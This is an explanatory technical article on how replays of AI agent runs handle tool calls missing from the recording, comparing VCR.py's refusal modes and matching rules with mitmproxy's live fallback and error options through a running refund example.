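# What to do when a replayed AI agent makes a tool call that is not in the recording

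## What a replay is, and how a call comes to be missing from the recording

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database lookup, a document search or a payment service. Developers and auditors often want to run an agent again without touching the real services. To do this, they save the calls from one run, together with the responses, in a *recording*. A *replay* is a new run in which some or all of the responses come from the recording. Testers of web software were using this technique before AI agents existed. They store HTTP traffic in a file, which some libraries call a cassette, and feed the stored responses back to the program under test.

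During a replay, the agent may make a call that has no response in the recording, which is called a *miss*. For example, it may word a search differently, add a step, or pay out a different amount. The replay system can refuse the call and stop, send it to the real service (*live fallback*), or return an error that the system generates itself (*error injection*). Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, warns that a fixed list of responses is not enough once an agent asks different questions, because unmatched calls "need an explicit handling rule". The rule is especially important to auditors because a miss may show that the agent behaved differently, or may result only from a different timestamp or a gap in the recording.

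### The agent loop and what a recorder stores

Consider a customer-service agent with a complaint about order 1041. The program around the model assembles a context: the instructions, the customer's message, a list of the available tools. The model generates text from that context. The program parses the text into an action, here the call `lookup_order(1041)`, runs the tool, adds the response to the context and calls the model again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of this loop as

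Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

where Sᵣ is the agent's state in round r (the goal, the conversation, retrieved material, the tools and the condition of the outside world), Yᵣ the text that the model generates, Aᵣ the action that the program parses from it, and Oᵣ the observation that the tool returns. Oᵣ depends on the outside world as well as on the action, so the same lookup can return something else a week later. The model never touches the order database itself. It only produces a request, which the program carries out, and the program can just as well take the response from a file.

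Suppose that the agent makes three calls and closes the case:

```
lookup_order(1041)
search_policy("refund window")
issue_refund(1041, 40)
```

A recorder logs both model calls and tool calls. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that writes a line of JSON for each call. The line for a model call contains the messages sent, the model's parameters, the tool descriptions and the provider's response. The line for a tool call contains the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value and any error. Each line also has an identifier and a hash of the input, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the input does. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) also records routing decisions, where the program picks its next branch, and keeps metadata such as the model version so that a later reader can tell if it has changed.

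The recording does not capture what happens inside a tool. The entry for `issue_refund` has the arguments and the confirmation, but not the steps the payment system took to move the money. Chawla and Koul point out that a stored response can faithfully replace a call only if the output depends on the recorded input alone. A tool that reads a clock or a database does not meet that condition.

Khatchadourian defines an execution τ as a list of triples, each with a tool name, its arguments and its result. The recording is R = C(τ), where C keeps only what the recorder captures. A call made during replay can be missing from R either because the agent didn't make it in the original run or because the recorder didn't capture it.

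### Full replay, live-model replay and live rerun

In a *full replay*, every response comes from the recording, including the model's, and only the program code between the calls executes. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder with such a mode. It reruns the recorded command and supplies the stored responses to model calls and to tool calls made over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. By default, NovaFabric ends the replay at any *divergence*, meaning any difference between the sequence of calls in the replay and in the recording. Divergences include a call without a recorded response and a recorded response that no call used.

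In a full replay, the model can't choose a new call. The stored text of its last turn contains `issue_refund(1041, 40)`, and the program will make that call again unless someone has changed the code that parses the text, builds the request or runs the tool. For instance, if a developer adds a currency field, the call becomes `issue_refund(1041, 40, "USD")`, for which the recording has no response. A miss in a full replay therefore means that the code has changed, unless it comes from a value that the code takes from a clock or a random-number generator. Chawla and Koul repeated full replay 20 times on six small recorded incidents and reproduced the recorded run every time without calling a model. The models in their benchmark were fixed stand-ins, so the result confirms that the replay mechanism works but doesn't test it with a real provider.

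A *live-model replay* runs the model again but takes the tool responses from the recording. In each round, the model receives the stored response to its latest call and generates the next call. Where the original run called `search_policy("refund window")`, the model might now generate a different call, so this is the kind of replay in which the agent itself can make an unrecorded call. It is also the most useful kind for an auditor, who can see what the agent would do in the same situation without issuing a real refund. To choose a response, the system compares certain parts of the new call, such as the tool's name and arguments, with those of the stored calls. The parts it compares are called the *matching key*.

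In a *live rerun* both the model and the tools are real. No call can be missing from the recording, because nothing looks up responses there. But the shop may have edited its refund policy since the recording, order 1041 may already show a refund, and the agent may pay out again. Khatchadourian notes that calling a live tool against changed data tests something different from running the agent against a frozen response. If the two runs differ, the cause could be the agent or its environment, and the rerun can't show which.

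### Two designs that avoid the question

In some replay systems, an unmatched call cannot occur. *AgentReplay* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compare serving systems, the software that runs a model on its processors, by making each do exactly the same work. The recorder stores the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the dependencies between calls, and the time each tool took. During the replay, a driver program follows the recorded dependencies without asking the agent to choose its actions. The model still performs its full computation, but the system replaces each token it picks with the recorded one, and uses timed waits instead of running the tools. On one programming task, this cut the variation in total running time between repeats, measured as standard deviation over mean, from 25.58% to 0.66%. The method cannot be used to audit behaviour, because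 it overwrites any deviation from the recording at the first token that differs.

AgentRewind is instead meant to help an agent recover when it gets stuck in the middle of a task. The agent selects an earlier checkpoint, and the system restores everything before it. It reuses logged model responses and tool results without calling the provider or the tools, and restores workspace files from snapshots. Everything from the model call at the checkpoint onward runs live. The agent makes no choices in the restored part, and later calls don't need recorded responses. However, the live calls have real effects. AgentRewind can undo changes to workspace files but not calls to external services. If the customer-service agent went back from its last step to the policy search, the payment of 40 would stand, and the agent could pay it again.

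### Causes of a missing call

When an agent does choose again, the most common reason for a different call is sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoder draws one. "Refund window" and "refund time limit" are both plausible continuations, so a new draw can produce either. Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder always take the most likely token, but not every provider allows this. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets temperature, or the related parameters top_p and top_k, to a non-default value.

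Even at temperature zero, the same request can yield different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server groups many users' requests into batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user controls. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

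To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After it rewrote the numerical routines so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 texts were identical. The deterministic routines are slower: in a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions and 26 with the standard software. Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so an auditor who sends requests to a hosted model usually cannot. A fixed random seed does not help, because it controls the random draw and not the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism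 in LLM Inference* finds that responses also change with the number and version of the graphics processors, so moving an open model to other machines can alter them. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

A variation that is harmless in a paragraph of text, such as a changed birthplace, can alter a tool call in an agent, and the response to that call then affects everything the agent does afterwards. Pan and colleagues ran two programming tasks 50 times each with the decoder always choosing the most likely token. The number of tool calls still varied by 9.5% on one task and 28.9% on the other (standard deviation divided by mean), and 31 of the 50 runs on the more variable task ended in unproductive loops of repeated calls and text. These figures show that the calls vary, but they don't measure how many would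 have been missing from a recording.

Other misses happen because someone changed something on purpose. A new prompt or model is often the reason for the replay, and unrecorded calls are then to be expected. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to and hands tasks to subagents more readily than earlier models did, so a recording made with an older model may well lack the calls that these behaviors produce. A changed input has the same effect, even if the customer's message stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, memory and the set of available tools among the things that can differ while the visible request does not. An auditor may also edit a stored response to see how the agent reacts. If the edited lookup shows that the customer paid 400 for order 1041, an unrecorded refund of 400 may be correct.

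A replayed call can also differ from the recorded one in its bytes even though the agent made the same choice. The request may include the current time, a random identifier or a session token that won't repeat. Redaction can also cause a mismatch. If a recorder strips a customer's password from the stored call and the replayed call still contains it, the two no longer match. NovaFabric handles this by matching MCP calls after redaction. Khatchadourian advises removing such differences deliberately, and not dropping a field just to make the runs agree more often. A rule that ignores too much will treat different calls as equal. For example, the order of the fields in a JSON object may not matter to a tool, but a changed account identifier usually does.

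Finally, the agent may repeat a call from the original run that the recorder lost. By default, NovaFabric logs errors in its own capture code and carries on, so that a fault in the recorder never stops the agent. At its lower capture levels, it also keeps only a fingerprint of some tool results, which is enough to detect a change but cannot serve as a response. Khatchadourian reports a similar loss in his own experiments. When the agent's decision had changed between runs, his software rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool outputs empty, so the data was missing from the cases that most needed explaining. An empty list can also easily be mistaken for the output of a tool that returned nothing, and a replay system could serve it as a real response.

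### The refund example

Suppose that an auditor puts the customer-service agent through a live-model replay and sees these calls:

| Step | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lookup_order(1041)` | `lookup_order(1041)` |
| 2 | `search_policy("refund window")` | `search_policy("refund time limit")` |
| 3 | `issue_refund(1041, 40)` | `issue_refund(1041, 400)` |

The policy search is the *first divergence*, the earliest point at which the two sequences differ. A human reader would take the two queries for the same question, but a system whose matching key includes the full arguments finds no stored response. This is a *false miss*, a miss caused by a difference that does not matter. The same key correctly produces a miss on the refund, where the new amount is ten times the recorded one and the recorded response does not belong to the new call.

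If the key is only the tool's name, the results are reversed. The search correctly receives the stored policy text, but the refund of 400 receives the stored confirmation of a refund of 40. This is a *false hit*, meaning that the replay returns a recorded response to a call that differs from the recorded one in a way that matters. The replay then finishes without any sign of an error.

How the replay system handles the search also affects what the auditor can conclude from the refund. If the system refuses the reworded query and stops, the agent never requests the 400. If it forwards the query, the agent reads today's policy, which may have become more generous since the recording. If it returns an error, the agent has to settle the amount without having seen any policy, and the replay system may have caused any strange amount. The 400 is good evidence that the agent's behavior has changed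 only if the agent receives the stored policy text, because it then decides on the same information as in the original run.

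## VCR.py: refusing a request that was not recorded

VCR.py is a Python version of VCR, a Ruby library that records HTTP traffic in cassettes. By default, VCR.py refuses any request that an existing cassette does not contain. Programmers were refusing unrecorded requests long before anyone replayed an AI agent. VCR dates from 2010 and was inspired by a tool named NetRecorder. By 2018, other programmers had written versions in 15 more languages, according to rOpenSci's *vcr* (2018), which describes the one for R.

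### From request to response

While a cassette is in use, VCR.py replaces parts of the HTTP libraries that it supports, so it receives each request before the request leaves the machine. According to VCR.py's *Source code for vcr.cassette*, it then takes these steps:

1. It runs the request through any filters that the user has set up. A filter can delete a header or rewrite a field.
2. It goes through the stored requests in the order of recording and compares each with the new one. The setting `match_on` lists the parts to compare, which form the matching key.
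3. It returns the response of the first stored request that matches and that it has not used before, and marks that response as played.
4. If it finds no such response, it either raises an error or sends the request to the real server and saves the answer, depending on the *record mode*.

VCR.py intercepts the agent's requests to the model provider along with its tool calls. To replay with a live model, an auditor can list the provider's address in the `ignore_hosts` option. According to VCR.py's *Advanced Features*, requests to an ignored host reach the real server as if VCR.py were absent. The model then runs live, while the tool responses still come from the cassette. VCR.py does not intercept tools that don't use HTTP, so a tool that edits a local file will really edit it during the replay.

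### The four record modes

VCR.py's *Usage* page defines four record modes, which behave as they do in the Ruby library:

| Mode | Request with a stored response | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| `once` (default) | Replays the response | Raises an error if the cassette exists; otherwise contacts the server and records |
| `none` | Replays the response | Raises an error |
| `new_episodes` | Replays the response | Contacts the server and adds the answer to the cassette |
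| `all` | Contacts the server and records | Contacts the server and records |

The modes `once` and `none` differ only when there is no cassette. If an auditor mistypes the file name in `once` mode, VCR.py finds no file, sends every call to the real service and records the answers, so the customer-service agent pays a real refund. In `none` mode, the same typo stops the run at the first call. A damaged file carries a similar risk. VCR.py used to treat one as empty without notice, and since version 9.3.1 it logs a warning, according to its *Changelog*.

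The documentation recommends `none` for code that makes potentially dangerous requests, and guarantees that no new HTTP request will go out. The guarantee does not cover ignored hosts or HTTP libraries that VCR.py does not intercept. Bugs have also broken it. Before version 9.4.0, requests through one type of proxy bypassed the cassette, and some other requests could reach the network even when the cassette was write-protected. An auditor whose agent has a payment tool should therefore also block network access, which the separate pytest-recording plugin can do, or withhold the real credentials.

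The `new_episodes` mode is a form of live fallback. It writes new responses into the same file as the old ones, which mixes the replay with the original run. The `all` mode can destroy the original recording. Since version 8.4.0, each newly recorded call replaces every stored call it matches, so under a loose matching rule one new request can replace many old ones. An auditor who uses either mode should work on a copy of the recording.

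### The error and its list of similar requests

When VCR.py refuses a request, it raises `CannotOverwriteExistingCassetteException`. The name means that VCR.py could handle the request only by adding to a cassette that it may not change. Users found this hard to follow. The-Compiler (2024), in *CannotOverwriteExistingCassetteException when no cassette exists is confusing*, complained that the error appeared even when there was no cassette to overwrite. Version 9.0.0 has a rewritten message.

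VCR.py's *Debugging* page has an example in which the recorded request asked a Google service for 500 results and the new one asks for 200. The message gives the reason for the refusal, the new request, the record mode and the compared fields. It then lists the closest recorded requests, at most three of them in full, with the differences. Here it shows that only the query part of the address has changed. For requests that differ in the body, it prints a short comparison of the two bodies. The exception also carries a reason code that other programs can read:

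- `cassette_not_found`: VCR.py could not load the file, and the record mode does not allow a new one.
- `already_played`: the cassette has matching requests, but the replay has used up their responses.
- `no_match`: the cassette has similar requests, but none that matches.
- `nothing_similar`: the cassette has nothing like the request.

Under a strict matching rule, `already_played` shows an auditor that the agent made the same call more times than in the original run. Older versions reported this case poorly. A GitHub issue describes errors in which VCR.py refused a request even though no matcher had failed.

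An earlier version of the code ranks the "closest" stored requests by how many of the compared fields agree, without considering meaning. If the new request is a search, a stored search with different wording and an unrelated stored refund get the same rank when both went to the same address and differ from the new request only in the body.

VCR.py raises the exception inside the agent's own program. If nothing catches it, the run ends. But the program may catch errors from tools and pass the text to the model so that it can try something else. The refusal then becomes error injection, and the injected text includes part of the recording. In the refund example, the model would see that the stored query was "refund window" and could copy it, receive the stored response and carry on along the recorded path. To avoid this, an auditor should make the program stop on this exception.

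### Default matching and tools at a single address

By default, VCR.py compares the method (such as GET or POST), the scheme (http or https), the host, the port, the path and the query string, but not the headers or body, according to its *Configuration* page. The Ruby library, VCR, has an equivalent default because the method and address together identify what the program is requesting in a typical RESTful service, according to its *request matching* page. Such a service might offer order 1041 at `/orders/1041` and order 1042 at `/orders/1042`, so a request for one would not match a recorded request for the other.

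Tools that use the Model Context Protocol over HTTP do not work this way. In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server has a single address, and the client sends every request to it as a separate POST. In the format of an example from the Model Context Protocol blog, the recorded refund would look roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

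{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":3,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"issue_refund",
           "arguments":{"order":1041,"amount":40}}}
```

The tool's name is in a header and in the body, and the arguments are in the body. By default, VCR.py ignores headers and bodies when matching requests, so all tool calls to one server match each other, even calls to different tools. VCR.py returns the first unused match, so the agent's second call receives the second recorded response, whatever the call was.

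This does no harm as long as the agent makes the same calls in the same order. Suppose instead that the agent looks up the order twice before it continues, and that the cassette holds only the three tool calls of the original run:

| Call in the replay | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| `lookup_order(1041)` | The order |
| `lookup_order(1041)` | The refund policy |
| `search_policy("refund window")` | The confirmation of a refund of 40 |
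| `issue_refund(1041, 40)` | An error, with the reason `already_played` |

Before the agent has asked for a refund, it reads that the refund has gone through. VCR.py then refuses the only call that would have moved money, even though that exact call is in the recording. The log helps little because it identifies requests by method and address, which are the same for all four calls.

Adding `body` to `match_on` prevents this mix-up. VCR's *Matching on Body* page shows the Ruby equivalent, using two POST requests to the same address with different bodies and different recorded responses. By default, grpcvcr, a cassette library for the remote-call system gRPC, has a similar gap. According to its *Request Matching* page, two calls to the same method match the same response regardless of their content.

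### Using one response several times

VCR.py plays each stored response once. In one test in Debian's copy of the project's *test_record_mode.py*, the cassette holds two responses to the same request. The first two requests succeed and the third raises the exception. The Ruby library VCR has the same rule because, according to its *playback repeats* page, a real server may answer identical requests differently, so repeating a response makes the test less accurate.

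An agent may have a harmless reason to repeat a lookup, and the option `allow_playback_repeats` lets it do so. With this option, however, VCR.py always returns the first matching response. If the original agent checked a payment twice and saw "pending" and then "paid", the replayed agent will see "pending" every time it checks. The problem is worse with the default matching rule, because every call to an MCP server would receive the first recorded response. The agent would then get the details of order 1041 in response to both its policy search and its refund.

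### Matching rules from strict to loose

The strictest rule compares everything in the request, including the headers and body. In VCR.py's *Source code for vcr.matchers*, the `headers` matcher requires the two requests to have equal sets of headers, so a new access token or timestamp in a header causes a miss on an otherwise identical call. The user can filter out the headers that change or leave headers out of the comparison.

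A *header-insensitive* rule compares the address and the body. VCR.py's `body` matcher parses JSON before comparing, so spacing and field order make no difference, while `raw_body` compares the unparsed text. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), every request since the July 2026 revision carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in addition to the tool call, and clients should also identify themselves. If the auditor has updated the client software from version 1.0 to 1.1, a comparison of whole bodies can therefore fail on every call. If the client numbers its requests in sequence, one extra call also changes the `id` of every later request, which can stop those requests from matching. Some agent recorders ignore such identifiers for this reason.

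VCR.py can remove these differences in several ways and still compare request bodies. A filter can delete the client's details from both requests before VCR.py compares them. The option `filter_sensitive_data` replaces a password with a placeholder in the file and restores the password when it loads the file, so a redacted call still matches. The function `get_metadata` stores a random seed in the cassette, so a program that takes its identifiers from that seed produces the same ones in the replay.

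A *body-insensitive* rule, such as VCR.py's default, ignores the arguments. A *fuzzy* rule accepts bodies that are similar but not equal. VCR.py has no built-in fuzzy matcher, but users can register their own function that takes two requests and checks whether they match.

One obvious choice is to compare the arguments as text. Python's standard library includes a similarity score,

similarity = 2M / T

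where M is the number of characters that the two texts have in common, in matching stretches, and T is the total number of characters in both. "Refund window" and "refund time limit" share 8 of 30 characters in this sense, so they score 16/30, or 0.53. The refund arguments "1041, 40" and "1041, 400" score 16/17, or 0.94. The harmless change looks much larger than the serious one. Any threshold low enough to accept the reworded search will also accept a refund of ten times the amount.

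A better rule treats each tool differently. The following matcher, for a cassette that contains only MCP requests, requires the same tool and the same arguments but accepts any wording in a policy search:

```python
def same_tool_call(r1, r2):
    a, b = json.loads(r1.body), json.loads(r2.body)
    assert a["method"] == b["method"], "different MCP method"
    p, q = a["params"], b["params"]
    assert p.get("name") == q.get("name"), "different tool"
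    if p.get("name") != "search_policy":
        assert p.get("arguments") == q.get("arguments"), "different arguments"
```

Under this rule, however, a search for "shipping costs" would receive the stored text about refunds. Because a matcher can only accept or reject, VCR.py takes the first acceptable response and does not look for the best one. If the original agent searched for refunds and then for shipping, and the replayed agent searches in the opposite order, each query receives the other's results.

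### Counting the errors in the refund example

The table below applies each rule to the three calls in the replay that searches for "refund time limit" and requests a refund of 400. The results hold if the client software and request numbers are the same in both runs. Each call is treated separately, as if a refusal did not end the run. Both text-similarity rules also require the tool's name to match.

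| Matching rule | Lookup | Reworded search | Refund of 400 | False misses | False hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with a timestamp in a header | Miss | Miss | Miss | 2 | 0 |
| Header-insensitive | Hit | Miss | Miss | 1 | 0 |
| Body-insensitive (default) | Hit | Hit | Hit | 0 | 1 |
| Text similarity of at least 0.5 | Hit | Hit | Hit | 0 | 1 |
| Text similarity of at least 0.8 | Hit | Miss | Hit | 1 | 1 |
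| Separate rule for each tool | Hit | Hit | Miss | 0 | 0 |

A stricter comparison usually reduces false hits but increases false misses, while the similarity rule with a threshold of 0.8 makes both errors. The per-tool rule works because its author knew that wording doesn't matter in a policy search and that the amount matters in a refund. The requests don't contain that information.

A false miss is also easier for an auditor to catch than a false hit, which raises no exception. The exception for a false miss shows both requests side by side, and a person can see within seconds that the queries mean the same thing. For an audit, it therefore makes sense to start with a strict rule and relax it for one tool at a time, after reading the misses.

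### The case for refusing and the case against

In `none` mode, VCR.py refuses an unrecorded request, so the request has no effect on the outside world and adds nothing to the recording. A replayed agent that asks for 400, for example, gets no money. Every response the agent read before the refusal came from the cassette. If the matching rule is strict, the auditor also knows that each response belonged to the call that received it.

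Refusing unrecorded requests does not catch every divergence. If the replayed agent skips the policy search and pays 40 at once, VCR.py finds a stored response for both of its calls under a suitable strict rule and raises no error. The only trace is the unused search response, which the auditor has to detect by checking the cassette's `all_played` property at the end. NovaFabric treats an unused response as a divergence by default.

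The main objection is that the run ends too early. In the refund example, under the rule that ignores headers, the reworded search alone ends the run before the payment. Longer runs are more likely to end early. If each call independently had a 5% chance of a harmless rewording, an agent making 20 calls would finish without a refusal only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

A refused request is a minor nuisance in ordinary software testing. The same code usually sends the same request, so a miss probably means that something changed, and the programmer can fix the change or record again. The recommended fix in VCR.py's error message is to run once in `new_episodes` or `all` mode if the request changed on purpose, or to loosen the matching if the difference appears on every run. An auditor cannot record again with live payment tools, because recording the new call would pay the refund.

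## mitmproxy: forwarding an unrecorded request, or answering it with an error

mitmproxy is a proxy, a program that passes traffic between a client and the servers it contacts and can read or change that traffic on the way. It can also answer requests from a recording. If a request has no stored response, mitmproxy by default forwards it to the real server, whereas VCR.py by default refuses it. The user can also have mitmproxy close the connection or return an empty response with a status code such as 404.

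mitmproxy runs as a separate program, so it works with agents written in any language. Unlike VCR.py, which runs inside the agent's program, it cannot interrupt the agent with an exception. The agent's program gets a response or loses its connection, and its own code determines what happens next.

### Setting up a replay

In *server-side replay*, the agent sends requests and mitmproxy returns the stored responses. In *client-side replay*, mitmproxy sends the recorded requests to the real server again, one at a time, according to its *Features* page. Client-side replay of the refund recording would pay the customer another 40. The options `server_replay` and `client_replay` have similar names, so an auditor should check the command before running it.

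The following commands use mitmdump, the command-line version of mitmproxy. The first makes a recording and the second starts a live-model replay:

```
mitmdump -w refund.flow

mitmdump --set server_replay=refund.flow \
         --set server_replay_extra=404 \
         --set ignore_hosts=model.example.com \
         --set connection_strategy=lazy \
         --set keepserving=true
```

mitmproxy's *Options* lists six values for `server_replay_extra`, which controls what happens when a request matches nothing in the recording. `forward`, the default, sends the request to the real server. `kill` ends the request without a response. `204`, `400`, `404` and `500` each return an empty response with that status code. The setting applies to every unmatched request, so a refund is handled the same way as a policy search.

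The option `ignore_hosts` lets requests to the model provider through without processing. Without it, mitmproxy also answers unmatched model calls with errors under the setting `404`. Under `forward`, if the recording contains the model's responses, the first model request of the replay may be identical to the recorded one, and mitmproxy then returns the stored response without running the model. The auditor may mistake that response for a fresh decision by the model.

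Unless the `keepserving` option is set, mitmdump exits when playback ends. If the recording holds only the three tool calls, playback ends with the refund, but the agent still has to call the model once more to write its reply to the customer. That call also goes through the proxy, and it fails if the proxy has exited.

By default, mitmproxy also opens a connection to the real server early, even for a request that it will answer from the recording. This connection doesn't carry the agent's request, but it makes an offline replay fail. andrewMoz asked how to avoid it in an older version, in *Possible to playback HTTP/2 with upstream cert sniffing disabled (upstream_cert=false)*. According to the reply, the proxy had to find out whether the server supported HTTP/2 before it knew whether it would replay a response. mitmproxy's changelog says that the setting `connection_strategy=lazy` lets it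 replay responses without connecting to the server. A later change also stopped lazy mode from connecting early to fetch certificate details.

### What mitmproxy compares

mitmproxy's documentation contains two descriptions of the matching key that do not agree. The features page says that mitmproxy uses "only the URL and request method" by default. The list of options includes `server_replay_ignore_content`, which leaves the body out of the comparison and is off by default. That option would have no purpose if mitmproxy never compared the body. The documentation of version 0.8 of mitmproxy made the narrower claim that matching leaves out the request headers.

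*mitmproxy server playback with 404s and reversed flow* (davehunt, 2021) is a copy of mitmproxy's replay code with a few changes for Mozilla. For each request, the code computes a SHA-256 hash of the scheme, method, path, body, host, port and query parameters, along with any headers the user has named. The user can choose to ignore the body, host, port or query parameters. Two requests match if their hashes are equal, so under the default settings a different body causes a miss, contrary to the features page.

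A user's experience, reported by galactic_cowboy in *Server replay with POST*, agrees with the code. He had recorded several POST requests to one address, with different bodies and different responses. Under the default rule, mitmproxy found no match for any of them. When he set it to ignore the content, every request received the first recorded response. When he also set it to remove each response after use, it returned the responses in their recorded order, whatever the requests contained. The default rule had failed because his own software had written the wrong data into the recording. After he fixed this, the default rule matched each request to the correct response.

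These options change the matching key:

| Option (each begins with `server_replay_`) | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `ignore_content` | Leaves out the body | Off |
| `ignore_host`, `ignore_port` | Leave out the server's name or port | Off |
| `ignore_params` | Leaves out the named query parameters | None |
| `ignore_payload_params` | Leaves out the named form fields in the body | None |
| `use_headers` | Adds the named headers | None |

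For agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), mitmproxy's default is safer than VCR.py's. All three calls in the refund example go to the same address, but their bodies differ, so mitmproxy can tell them apart. But it compares the whole JSON body, so a new request number or client version causes a false miss. The option `ignore_payload_params` doesn't help, because it works only on web forms and MCP sends JSON. An auditor who wants to ignore a single JSON field has to write a script.

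A user can also turn on `ignore_content` and add the `Mcp-Name` header, which contains the tool's name, to the matching key. The key then includes the tool's name but not its arguments, which leads to the false hit on the refund of 400 described earlier.

An auditor should try any ignore rule on two test requests before relying on it. In *Server_replay_ignore_params usage*, a user configured mitmproxy to ignore the query parameter `App`, but it still did not replay a response recorded with `App=a1` for a request with `App=a2`. The user also found that when they passed several `--set` options for the same list, mitmproxy kept only the last value.

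### A script that looks for the closest request

mitmproxy has no fuzzy matching, but bebef1987 (2018) posted a replay script that does. The script groups the stored requests by address and gives each one a score for its similarity to the new request. Equal sets of query parameter names earn 3 points. Each shared parameter can earn up to 4 more, and form fields count in the same way. An identical body of any other type earns 4 points.

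This scoring works poorly for MCP calls. They have no query parameters, so every stored call gets 3 points for matching on the empty set, and only an identical body adds more. The search for "refund time limit" and the request to pay 400 each score 3 against all three stored calls, including the refund. The script always returns a response if it has one for that address, even though the scores don't show which stored call is closest.

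The script also has a bug that makes it log the request with the highest score but return the last request it examined. When these differ, the log shows a response that the client never received. An auditor who relied on the log would reconstruct the run incorrectly, so a log of matches should include the response that the system actually sent.

### Repeated calls and an exhausted recording

mitmproxy removes a stored response after using it. If the original agent looked up order 1041 once and the replayed agent does so twice, the second lookup is a miss. Under the default setting it goes to the real database, where order 1041 already shows the refund of 40 from the original run. The agent would see an order without a refund and, a moment later, the same order with one, although it has not yet issued any.

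The option `server_replay_reuse` keeps responses available after use. According to *Upgrading Page Load Tests to Mitmproxy 7*, Mozilla needed it because pages otherwise loaded with different content from one repeat to the next. Mozilla also reversed the order of the stored responses, because its tests need only the logged-in version of a site such as Netflix. Its engineers log in by hand during recording, so the logged-out page is recorded first. For an agent, either order can be wrong. With the payment that was first "pending" and then "paid", reuse in the reversed order returns "paid" even at the first check.

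Another gap in the code that davehunt posted is that it checks the setting for unmatched requests only while at least one stored response remains. Suppose the recording holds the three tool calls, and the replayed agent makes all three and then issues the refund of 40 again. The third call used up the last response, so the code does nothing with the fourth, and the proxy forwards it to the payment service. The customer receives a real refund of 40 even though the auditor chose to block unrecorded requests.

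An auditor should test the installed version for this gap by sending one extra request to a harmless server after the recording has run out. If the server receives it, a simple fix is to record a request that the agent will never make. The unused response keeps the list from emptying, so the setting stays in force. Turning on reuse also keeps the list from emptying, but the second refund request would then receive the stored confirmation, and the auditor would not learn that the agent had tried to pay twice.

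The setting for unmatched requests also doesn't catch calls that the agent makes in the wrong order or leaves out. In *How can I fail server replay if the requests do not match?*, a user wanted a replay to fail in both cases as well as on an unexpected request, but mitmproxy's options cover only the unexpected request. If the agent pays the refund before it searches the policy, mitmproxy still returns the stored response for each call. The code can count the stored responses that remain, so a script could report omitted calls at the end of the run. An auditor has to compare the logs of the two runs to check the order.

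### Refreshed dates

By default, mitmproxy updates the dates in a stored response before sending it. It moves the `date`, `expires` and `last-modified` headers and the expiry times of cookies forward by the time that has passed since the recording. For example, a cookie that had an hour left when it was recorded will have an hour left in the replay. Without this adjustment, a replayed login could fail because its cookie had expired.

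The adjustment covers only headers, and an agent usually reads the body. Suppose the shop accepts refunds within 30 days of delivery, order 1041 was delivered on 10 June, and the original run took place on 30 June. If the auditor replays the run on 29 August, the stored body still has the delivery date of 10 June. An agent that knows today's date will calculate that 80 days have passed instead of 20, and may refuse the refund.

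The agent has then behaved correctly on inconsistent information. The auditor can prevent this by giving the agent the date of the original run. Turning off `server_replay_refresh` then makes sense too, so that the headers are consistent with that date.

### What live fallback adds to a replay

Live fallback lets the run continue and gives the agent a real response to the call it made. If the agent searches for "refund time limit", the real search service will probably return the same policy it returned for "refund window". A refusal would have ended the run over a harmless rewording, and a looser matching rule might have returned the wrong document. Live fallback may be the best choice for a tool that only reads data, if that data has not changed since the recording.

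With a tool that changes something, the agent repeats the effects of the original run or causes new ones. Under mitmproxy's default settings, the replay in the refund example runs as follows:

| Call in the replay | Source of the response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order(1041)` | Recording | None |
| `search_policy("refund time limit")` | Real search service | None |
| `issue_refund(1041, 400)` | Real payment service | The customer may receive 400 |

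On the last call, the matching rule correctly rejects the stored confirmation of 40 as a response to a refund of 400. But live fallback then forwards the call to the real service, so the agent can pay the money. With live fallback, a strict matching rule sends more calls to real services, including the unusual calls that an auditor most wants to catch before they take effect.

Live fallback also mixes information from two dates. The agent may read an order as recorded in June and a policy as it stands in August, a combination that no real agent ever faced. Live calls may also reuse identifiers from stored responses. A call that uses a session token that has since expired will fail, and a call that uses the number of a return the original agent opened can change that real return.

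Nobody can exactly repeat a run that contacts a real service, because the service may respond differently later. Live fallback is also not rare in long runs. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 20 calls, 64% of runs would contact a real service at least once.

An auditor can reduce this problem by saving the replay as a new recording. The option `save_stream_file` writes requests and responses to a file as they arrive. The replay code marks each response that came from the original recording, and mitmproxy can filter traffic by that mark, so the auditor can list which calls went to a real service. The auditor can also use the new file to rerun the agent on the same mixture of old and new responses. The new file should be separate from the original.

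If a test copy of the service exists, the option `map_remote` can redirect requests to it. The agent then gets a working response to an unrecorded call without any customer receiving money. The auditor should first check that the redirection doesn't stop recorded requests from matching. The test copy also needs the same orders and policies that the real service had when the recording was made, or it will introduce a third set of data.

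### Keeping a replay off the network

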